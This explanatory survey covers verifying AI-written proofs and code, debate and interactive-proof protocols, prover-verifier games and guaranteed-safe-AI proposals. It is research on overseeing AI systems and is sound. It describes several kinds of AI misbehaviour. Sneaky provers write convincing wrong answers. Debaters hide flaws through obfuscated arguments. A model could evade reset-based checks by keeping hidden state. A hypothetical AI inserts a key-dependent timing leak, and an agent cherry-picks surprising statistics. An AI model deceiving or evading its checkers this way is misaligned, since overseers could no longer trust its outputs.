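The second bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. Sizes on a 64-bit computer start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserved only 23. The program then read data into a space far too small for it, which can overwrite other parts of memory. This could affect any Lean program that reads data this way, whatever had been proved about it.

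The article's title makes the proofs sound less successful than they were, because the faults were outside the verified code, as with Fonseca's systems. Someone who had read the theorems carefully could have predicted the first fault. Fonseca and colleagues mention a similar result from an earlier study, which tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, a verified compiler. According to the zlib article, none of those were in CompCert's verified optimisations.

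The specification also changed within months. Slides from June (Lean, 2026) give a version of the zlib theorem in which a maximum output size set by the caller replaces the fixed limit. This is probably an improvement, but anyone who had approved the February theorem would have to read the new one.

### Cryptography at Microsoft

Microsoft is using Lean to verify SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library. Engineers write the code in Rust, a language for fast low-level software, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean, where people can prove theorems about it. De Moura stresses that the proofs concern the code as the engineers wrote it, not a simplified model. People therefore have to trust that the translation is correct. The engineers also keep rewriting the code for new hardware, so the proofs have to be updated.

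Cryptography suits this approach because published standards define what many algorithms should compute. But correct outputs don't guarantee security. De Moura imagines an AI system that rewrites a security library and introduces a step whose running time depends on the secret key. The new code passes every test, yet an attacker who measures the delays can learn about the key. A proof that the outputs are correct wouldn't rule this out either. Someone has to include constant running time in the specification and prove it at a level of detail that includes timing.

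### Proving a specification and writing one

Benchmarks for AI-written verified code measure different abilities. In most of them, people provide the specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) and Ye and colleagues' Vero, models must then write both the code and the proof. *AxDafny* (2026) tests a system on existing programs that lack only the hints a verifier needs to complete the proof. Agarwal and colleagues ask models to write the specification from a description in ordinary English. Dafny and Verus, in the table below, are verification systems that find many proof steps automatically.

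| Source | What AI had to write | Success |
|---|---|---|
| *A benchmark for vericoding*, September 2025 | Code and proof | 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus, 26.8% in Lean |
| *AxDafny*, June 2026 | Proof hints | 92.7% of 782 Dafny programs |
| Ye and colleagues, August 2026 | Code and proof | 87.3% of specifications, but only 27 of 43 whole projects, in Lean |
| Agarwal and colleagues, May 2026 | Specification | 77.8% of 581 problems, in Verus |

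The last two rows give the best model's results. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and newer models would probably do better on all of them.

Proofs about programs now take less human effort. *We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) reports that engineers on seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. It also describes a decompressor for the Zstandard format that the blogger wrote in Lean. Language models proved four properties of its decoding table in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The models also had to change the code that builds the table, because the blogger's version was hard to reason about.

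In five cases, agents on Vero similarly avoided a difficult algorithm by writing a simpler one that met the same specifications. The agents proved all 250 specifications this way, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. Their code was correct but less efficient, which the specifications allowed.

A model can write a working program without being able to state correctly what the program should do. Agarwal and colleagues took problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site where contestants try to break each other's solutions with awkward inputs, and used those inputs to test specifications written by models. One model, GPT-5.3-Codex, wrote correct specifications for 57.8 percent of the problems. Of the problems it specified incorrectly, 187 had comparable results for ordinary programming, and the model had solved 153 of these correctly in Python.

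Even measuring how well AI writes specifications is difficult. *VERINA* (2025) tried to prove that AI-written specifications were equivalent to reference versions and succeeded for fewer than 4 percent, although more than 40 percent passed tests. Most of this gap seems to come from weak provers, since the tests were accurate.

### When AI writes all three

*AlgoVeri* (2026) defines verified code generation as producing the code, the specification and the proof together. If one AI system produces all three, an accepted proof still shows that the code meets the specification, but it gives much less reason to think that either is what the user wanted.

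Suppose a user asks for a guest list in alphabetical order. The model writes a program that compares names by the numeric codes of their characters, in which capital letters come before lowercase ones, so "Zoe" comes before "adam". It uses the same comparison in the specification and proves that the program meets it, but the list is still wrong. The redundancy that protected Fonseca's systems fails here because one misunderstanding caused the same error in both the program and the specification.

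If the code is right but the specification is too strict, the proof fails and someone can investigate. Specifications that are too loose are common and give no such warning. GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should in 76.6 percent of Agarwal's problems, but in almost a fifth of all the problems they also accepted something they should have rejected. Asking the model to review its own work helped only partly, since it still approved 49 of 191 demonstrably wrong specifications.

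De Moura reports that in one weekend, ten AI agents built Radix, a small programming language with 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines of Lean, and that he wrote none of it. Two of the theorems show that Radix programs run exactly as a set of 16 rules prescribes. If the agents had misunderstood how a loop should work, they could have made the same mistake in the rules and in the program that runs Radix code, and the theorems would still hold. A person who wants to know what these theorems establish should start with the 16 rules.

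That person still has to decide whether the rules describe a language anyone wants. More generally, people have to decide which inputs a program should expect, which properties matter, and what should happen if an assumption fails. An AI system can suggest answers, but reviewers tend to approve formal statements when they only read them, as the experiments with temporal logic showed. Fonseca's sabotage test suggests a more demanding review, in which the AI system could look for the worst program that still meets the specification and show the reviewer what it does. For example, a reviewer who had specified only that a sorting program's output must be in order could be shown a program that takes 3, 1, 2 and returns an empty list.

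## How a weak checker can test a strong prover

For many problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. A reviewer can see at once that a program turns 3, 1, 2 into an empty list, even if a machine searched for hours to find that program. Computer scientists have built a theory around this gap, in which a prover makes a claim and supports it, and a checker with much less time and computing power accepts or rejects the claim.

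A good checking procedure has two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the procedure can get it accepted.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the checker rejects it except with some small probability, whatever the prover does.

Completeness concerns only the honest prover, while soundness covers every possible prover, including ones far more capable than the checker and ones nobody has built yet. Someone who relies on a sound procedure therefore doesn't have to trust the prover or even know what it is. Lean's kernel is meant to be this kind of checker, and the formal proof is the evidence it checks.

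### Certificates

The simplest evidence is a certificate, a piece of information that makes a claim easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 may take you a while, but you can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking its factors grows quickly with the size of the number. RSA-260 is a 260-digit number from an old public factoring challenge, and Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored it on 3 September 2026. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) puts the work at about 4,900 GPU-days, or more than 13 years on a single graphics processor, and the cost at roughly $414,000. A laptop can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second. Lu used a known algorithm and code that AI agents had helped to optimise, but a person can check the product without knowing this.

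Many claims have no known certificate short enough to be useful. One completed grid proves that a number puzzle has a solution, but proving that it has none may require checking every possible grid. In other cases, the answer is so large that checking it by recalculation would take as long as finding it. Random questions can help with both problems.

### Testing a matrix product with coin flips

A matrix is a table of numbers. To multiply two matrices A and B by the schoolbook method, you combine each row of A with each column of B, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If both are 1,000 by 1,000, the product has a million entries, and each takes 1,000 multiplications, or a billion in total.

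Suppose a prover supplies a matrix C and claims that it is the product of matrices A and B. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that is much faster than multiplying A and B again. The checker flips a coin for each column of C to make a random list r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is the product, the two lists always agree.

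Here is a small case with one mistake, since the last entry of C should be 50:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 51
```

If the coins give r = (1, 1), then B times r is (11, 15), and A times that is (41, 93). But C times r is (41, 94), so the checker rejects. If the coins give r = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the checker misses the mistake, because the 0 removes the column that contains it. Two of the four possible lists expose the mistake.

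The check misses a wrong matrix of any size at most half the time. If an entry is wrong and all the coins except the one for its column are fixed, changing that last coin from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in the entry's row. The difference can therefore be zero for at most one of the coin's two outcomes.

For the large matrices, each round takes about 3 million multiplications, a million for each of the three products. Twenty rounds take 60 million instead of a billion. If the checker flips new coins for each round, the probability that a wrong matrix passes all twenty is at most 1 in 2²⁰, less than one in a million.

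The prover has to commit to C before the checker flips the coins. If it knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C without being caught. Unpredictable questions help a checker a great deal because superior intelligence doesn't help a prover guess a coin flip.

### Interactive proofs

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) turned this idea into a general notion of proof. In an interactive proof, the checker asks the prover questions, often random ones, and has a very small chance of accepting a false claim. The exact chance matters little because the checker can reduce it by repeating the procedure.

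The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised in 1990, is the best-known example. It verifies the sum of a formula's values without calculating them all. Take this formula, where x and y can each be 0 or 1:

g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy

Its four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the sum is 11. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that it is 12. One round goes as follows:

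1. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The right answer is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 5x + 3.
2. The checker adds the values of the prover's formula at x = 0 and x = 1. For the right answer these are 3 and 8, which make 11 and would expose the prover. It therefore has to send something else, such as 6x + 3, which gives 3 + 9 = 12.
3. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 999, say 7, and puts it in place of x. The false formula gives 45, so the prover has now committed itself to the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 45.

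The checker can test this smaller claim itself. The two values are 14 and 24, which add up to 38 and not the claimed total, so the checker rejects. The prover would have gone undetected only if the random number had been 0, where 6x + 3 and 5x + 3 agree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so any other false line would also have gone undetected for at most one random number.

With 30 variables, the sum has more than a billion terms. The protocol removes one variable per round, and after 30 rounds the checker has to evaluate the formula only once. If no variable is raised to a power above one and the checker picks at random from a million numbers each round, the chance that it accepts a false claim is at most 30 in a million.

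Logical statements can be rewritten as formulas of this kind. For instance, "x and not y" becomes x(1 − y). A prover can then show that a puzzle has no solution by proving that the number of solutions is 0. Adi Shamir built on this method to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems that interactive proofs with a fast checker can settle, and PSPACE is the set that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins a game with a limited number of moves if both sides play perfectly.

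The theorem has a limitation when part of the computation is a human judgment, such as whether a research paper is sound. In the example, the checker evaluated the formula at x = 7, although x was originally a choice between 0 and 1. A human judgment has no formula to evaluate at 7. Theorists model such a judgment as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to computations with arbitrary oracles.

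### Debate as a proof system

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method that needs no such formula but requires a second prover. Two AI models choose their own answers to a question, and may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

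Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She has to split this into a count for 0 to 49 and one for 50 to 99. If she correctly gives 15 for the lower half, she has to give 11 for the upper half, where there are only 10. Bob says the upper count is false, Alice splits it again, and they continue until she has to claim that a single number, say 91, is prime. The judge tries small factors and finds that 91 = 7 × 13. A count up to a billion needs only about 30 splits, and the judge only has to add at each step and test one number at the end.

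A debate follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues prove that, with a judge of modest computing power, the right answer wins under optimal play for every problem in PSPACE. But a judge who examines a single model's answer can settle only problems with short certificates. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for any problem debate can decide, there is a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

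"Optimal play" is a strong condition, because the theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since they don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. In practice they rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", whose truth they regard as an empirical question. Debate also lacks soundness in the sense defined above, because the judge rejects Alice's false count only if Bob is able and willing to find the false half.

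### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious problem they had found in tests with human debaters. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate obfuscation with prime numbers. Suppose Alice had claimed in 2025 that RSA-260 is prime. A standard test shows within seconds that a number of this size is not prime, but it doesn't find the factors. Alice divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. She and her opponent, Bob, both know that one of these claims is false. Bob has to say which one, but he would have to factor RSA-260 to trace the false claim to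 a single number, and that factorization took Lu 4,900 GPU-days. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, and she can make her argument with almost no computation.

Letting Bob win by saying that there must be a flaw somewhere wouldn't help, because he could say the same about a correct argument. The problem arises because real debaters have limited computing power, however capable they are. With unlimited computing power, Bob would find the factor, so the problem doesn't contradict the theorem about optimal play.

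### Protocols that limit the damage

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a protocol that the honest side can win with limited computing time. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps a person could judge, and Bob can challenge any one of them. A programmer, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own calculation can be quite short while the version people could judge is too long for it to produce.

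Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid writing everything out by changing Bob's task. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to pick a subclaim he estimated wrongly and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of four subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 75 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 1/4. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1/16. Her reward depends on the size of the error, so she gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

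Bob could also use low estimates to defeat a correct argument that depends delicately on every subclaim. The theorem therefore guarantees Alice a win only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the chances of its subclaims change slightly. If every argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of the way it defined stability, and three later co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected protocol still requires a lot of computation. The proven limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims but more than a billion for ten.

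Those three co-authors and a fourth researcher simplified the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026). Bob can either challenge one subclaim or win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support her, and counts 66 in favour. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. After 20 independent tries, her chance of escaping is about 0.3 percent. If she had counted only 50 papers in favour, a single false one would overturn the majority, and Bob could object that the argument is too sensitive.

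Debate saves more human checking when each subclaim rests on further evidence. With three levels and 99 subclaims under each claim, the bottom level has almost a million subclaims. Bob can get from the top to a false claim at the bottom with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64, so in about 300 debates, each with one human judgment, he has a more than 99 percent chance of catching Alice. Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other debater does.

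They also prove that no debate protocol that uses human judgment only as a source of answers can find a flaw with substantially fewer questions than theirs. This limit is a problem for debates about long chains of reasoning. If a proof needs all of its 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a Bob who can't tell which one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it. Unless someone finds a more robust way to divide up the argument, the debate takes as much work as checking every step, which a kernel can do but a person usually can't. Debate suits conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence and would still hold without a few of them.

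### Doing without an honest opponent

All these debates need one model that argues for the truth, and people may not know whether they have one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) therefore returns to a single prover. It gives interactive proofs for robust computations, whose results stay the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Such proofs can't cover every computation, because when a result depends on every answer, the checker would have to check them all.

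Guan and colleagues reduce the work such proofs require by resetting the AI model between questions, which a checker can't do with a human witness. The checker saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because the restored version has no record of the first question. This protection fails if the model can store information somewhere the reset doesn't erase.

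In Guan and colleagues' experiment, a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels stood in for the human judge. The claim to be checked was that most of the program's guesses favoured a particular digit. The checker needed to consult only about 80 of the 67 million guesses. Guan and colleagues concede that for a simple majority the checker could have sampled the guesses itself, without a prover. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, a case they did not test.

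Guan and colleagues' method is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Most proof systems in practical use give a weaker guarantee, which holds only if the prover can't solve certain hard problems. Guan and colleagues consider that assumption a questionable basis for supervising AI, because AI systems have recently produced results that would, if they survive review, refute a well-known conjecture about how hard some problems are.

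### When the checker is a person

Soundness applies only to claims that are stated exactly, such as "C is the product of A and B." Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science project. Its instructions may not say that it shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report the most surprising one. If the agent does this, Bob can point it out, but the judge has to decide whether the unwritten rule counts. Two judges may disagree, whereas the theorems assume that every question has one right answer.

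They also assume that the checker follows the procedure without error, though occasional slips do less harm than one might expect. Suppose a person running Freivalds' test misreads the final comparison in 1 percent of rounds. A wrong matrix still has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. The person would reject a correct matrix about 18 percent of the time, but could then repeat the test.

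Consistent mistakes are much more harmful. A person who makes up "random" 0s and 1s without a coin may fall into a pattern that a prover can exploit. If a debate depends on a false statement that the judge firmly believes, repeating it a hundred times will give the same result. Irving and colleagues suggest using the majority vote of several judges, which helps only if the judges don't share the belief. The theorems don't account for such errors because they define the human judgment as correct, so even a perfect debate only gives the answer that follows from what the judge believes.

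People may be able to judge some steps they don't understand. In a hypothetical example from Irving and colleagues, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long narrows to a short inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". Someone who has never heard these terms can still check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, much as a kernel does. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

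Finally, an honest prover must be able to find the proof. A computer can add up the billion terms of a sum with 30 variables, but with 300 variables there are more terms than atoms in the observable universe. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a similar objection to theories in which debate can answer any question in PSPACE. Even a superhuman AI system is unlikely to solve the hardest of these, so the paper argues the theory should focus on what models can learn.

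When a single prover can't find a proof, the checker rejects a true claim, which is frustrating but safe. In Irving and colleagues' original debate, the honest side may have to find the flaw, and if it can't, a false claim passes. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and Li make Alice lose in such cases, but they also reject some true claims whose only known arguments are delicate.

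## Overseeing machine reasoning that has no formal proof

Most of what people ask AI systems to do has no formal statement, so no kernel can check it. The success of formal proof still suggests a way to supervise AI in general. The argument goes like this:

1. People accept proofs that they cannot follow.
2. They can do so because a trusted check covers every step.
3. The person in charge therefore needs to understand only the question.
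4. So people could supervise AI reasoning of any kind in the same way.

Three requests to an AI agent show where this works and where it breaks down:

- **Prove this lemma.** The agent has to prove in Lean that the sum of two odd numbers is even.
- **Find the cause of this outage.** A shop's website went down at 3:10 a.m. The agent reports that the site's security certificate, which browsers use to confirm a site's identity, expired at that moment.
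- **Decide whether this plan is safe.** A hospital wants to replace its backup generator on a Sunday night. For six hours, intensive care would have only a rented battery if the mains failed. The agent concludes that this is safe.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of all three requests. Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem although nobody could work through all its calculations by hand, and shop owners and hospital boards routinely accept experts' conclusions without following the reasoning. But a hospital board relies on the expert's record and qualifications, and on having someone to hold responsible for mistakes. The second premise explains why people accept the result only in the case of the lemma.

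The kernel checks every step of the lemma's proof. For the outage, a program can confirm when the certificate expired, but it cannot rule out another fault at 3:10, because the logs may be incomplete. Engineers could let a certificate expire on a copy of the website. If the copy failed in the same way, they would know that the agent's explanation is possible, but a faulty router might still have caused the real outage.

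A program can check the arithmetic in the hospital's plan. If intensive care uses 50 kilowatts, it needs 300 kilowatt-hours for six hours, which a 400 kilowatt-hour battery can supply. But someone has to find out whether the ward uses 50 kilowatts and whether the battery still holds its rated capacity. Getting through one night on the plan would be weak evidence that it is safe, since a plan with a one in ten chance of disaster would usually work.

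The third premise also depends on the request. To supervise the lemma, a person has to read one line and two definitions, but the shop owner has to decide what "cause" means. Perhaps the certificate expired because a renewal script failed, the script failed because someone changed a password, and nobody noticed because the warnings went to a former employee. Each of these is a cause, and the useful one depends on what the owner wants to prevent. In the hospital's case, much of the difficulty is in defining "safe", because someone has to decide which harms count and how small the risk must be.

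So the conclusion doesn't follow for the outage or the plan. To make it hold in such cases, people can try to turn more requests into formal statements or look for a weaker check that could partly replace the kernel.

### Leaving people only the question

In *Asking the Right Question*, Stanford researcher Brando Miranda (2026) argues for formal statements. He was replying to colleagues who worried that models write faster than anyone can read, and that people would skim the output, trust it and become confident about things they couldn't explain. He thinks this worry assumes that checking means reading everything. With Lean, he writes, "I need to hold the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions", and the kernel checks the rest.

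A month later he added a comment on OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. He didn't understand the construction well enough to judge it, and he took this as support for his view that informal review alone will not keep up as machine-written arguments become too difficult for experts to follow.

Miranda considers a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, and he agrees that careless reading would still be a problem. But he thinks people could express mathematically most of what they care about, including love.

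Even if he is right about that, expressing a claim is much easier than establishing it. Anyone can write a formal statement that intensive care will have power all night, but proving it requires assumptions about the mains, the battery and the staff. A theorem in Lean usually assumes only the three standard axioms, which mathematicians accepted long ago. In the hospital's plan, nearly all the risk is in the assumptions, which an electrician has to check.

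### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to write such assumptions down and reason from them. They want powerful AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, as aircraft and nuclear power plants do. They don't think testing is enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A guarantee in their sense needs three parts:

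- **A world model,** which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings and how uncertain this is.
- **A safety specification,** which describes the effects that people will accept.
- **A verifier,** which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the hospital, the specification could be that the chance of intensive care losing power is below 1 in 10,000. Suppose that in the world model the mains has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during the six hours, the battery has a 1 in 100 chance of failing to take over, and the two failures are independent. The verifier multiplies these figures and gets 1 in 100,000, so the plan passes. But if both supplies run through the same switch, a fault there can cut off both. The calculation would then be wrong, and the verifier couldn't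 detect this, because it takes the world model as given.

A world model doesn't have to predict everything. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing human behaviour as a set of possibilities, all of which the verifier has to cover. Nobody knows which machines the nurses will switch on, but if all the equipment on the ward together draws at most 60 kilowatts, it will use at most 360 kilowatt-hours in six hours whatever the nurses do, and the battery is still large enough.

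The method can also allow for mistakes in the model. If the model has at most a 1 percent chance of being wrong in each hour, then something proved about all six hours holds in reality with probability at least 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent. The chance that the model is wrong could then be as high as 6 percent, far larger than the 1 in 100,000 risk that the verifier calculated.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where none is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. They also rank specifications from level 0 to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. They concede that specifications get much harder to write as AI systems become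 more general. For example, forbidding a chatbot from giving harmful advice requires defining harm and predicting what people will do with the advice.

### Objections from the physical world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that formal verification will soon provide guarantees against the most serious threats from AI. His main objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world where harm occurs. Engineers formally verified software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, which covered software bugs but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80 percent of the risk.

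He makes four further objections:

- **Complexity.** To predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, one would have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.
- **Data.** A simulation also needs to know the body's initial state. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes.
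- **Timing.** AI systems at the level of human experts might not help enough, since human experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems. Help from much more capable systems would come too late.
- **Identity.** A proof about a machine doesn't show that the machine in front of you is the one in the proof.

One reader replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the actual proposal, which was for DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine might only need to compare each order with a list, which doesn't require simulating anyone's body. This seems right for known pathogens, but a list gives no protection against a new virus, which is one of Dickson's concerns.

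Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified, rather than try to verify existing ones. Engineers have models and design rules for building safe things. An untrusted AI system could submit a design with a proof that the design follows those rules, and a simple program could check the proof. His main aim is infrastructure that hostile AI systems cannot break into.

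Another commenter accepted that people could prove that a program does what its owner wants, but did not think they could prove that it never harms anything else. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. To rule this out, the specification would have to describe every way the rest of the world can break.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that an AI system dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This is not very convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every way things could go wrong. They argue more convincingly that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so an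 electrician could look at the hospital's model and ask about the switch.

### What became of the programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

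Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so there was little point in paying a team to develop specialised ones. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, moves the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and verification. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

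The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is now concentrating on cybersecurity. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, produced verified software components that withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter.

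The new focus is more like the lemma than the hospital's plan, because a program's behaviour is much easier to define than a patient's safety. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* rejects proofs about the neural networks inside AI systems, a more ambitious use, as a nonstarter because they would take too many resources for models of realistic size.

Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will rest increasingly on specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme aims to help people audit these. Another part addresses Dickson's last objection by looking for ways to show people that a proof they didn't produce applies to the system they are using.

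### Training models to write checkable solutions

When no formal check is available, people can try to make a model's ordinary answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested one way to do this on school mathematics. They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct.

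Suppose the problem is that Anna has three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8 pencils. The prover has two roles:

- In the helpful role, it earns a reward for a correct solution that convinces the verifier: "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 8 = 28."
- In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for a convincing solution that is wrong: "3 × 12 = 36. She gives away 8 from each box, which makes 24, so 12 are left."

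The researchers then train a new verifier on solutions of both kinds, and the prover starts again against it. After several rounds, the sneaky prover needs much more training to fool the verifier, and the verifier can tell the helpful prover's solutions from the fakes.

Training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

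Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions in at most 45 seconds each. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions progressively harder for people to judge. With the new method, people judged the helpful solutions about as well at the end of training as at the start, although the model now solved many more problems. This is encouraging because the training used only the small verifier, not human judges. But in a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, people also got worse at recognising the sneaky solutions.

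The method makes the model less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the checkable model's accuracy at 60 percent, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee propose dividing the work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it.

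In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver alone got 57.0 percent of the test problems right, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9 percent. A model trained with a version of the older method got 22.3 percent right. Kim and Lee suggest that this model might have done better if it had been allowed to reason before writing its solution. They used small models that were already old, and they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

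Both methods must be trained on problems with known answers. A company could perhaps use past outages whose causes its engineers had established. Examples of safe and unsafe plans would be much harder to collect, because many unsafe plans turn out well.

### Debate with real judges

Debate lets a judge decide without following a whole solution, and in theory a weak judge can use it to settle very hard questions. Experiments test whether actual judges do better with a debate than without one. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and, in many experiments, must defend the wrong one half the time.

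*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews research in which judges did worse with a single adviser than with a debate. When both judge and adviser were human, many of the errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger AI advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often. So a person who relies on one persuasive system may judge less accurately as that system improves.

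Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about how much debate helps. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) attributes the difference partly to what the judges could see. Khan and colleagues found gains when the debaters had read a text hidden from the judge, so that a debater could help by quoting the decisive passage. Kenton and colleagues found weak effects or none when the judge saw the whole problem but was less capable than the debaters. The outage resembles the first case if the logs are too long for anyone to read, and a lemma with a proof in prose resembles the second.

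Elasky and colleagues tested the second case again with newer models. One model proposed an answer, another copy acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. Their scoring of the judges gave equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

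The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no measurable difference for the other two. In one of the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge could solve only 12.5 percent of the puzzles by itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5 percent. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which judges in those three pairs approved 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

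Elasky and colleagues found that a pair of critic and judge succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, if a critic objects that the shop's website began to fail at 3:04, six minutes before the certificate expired, the judge learns something important by looking up that time in the log, but not by merely noting that the critic disagrees. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique may be enough. Because there were only five pairs, these conditions are still a hypothesis.

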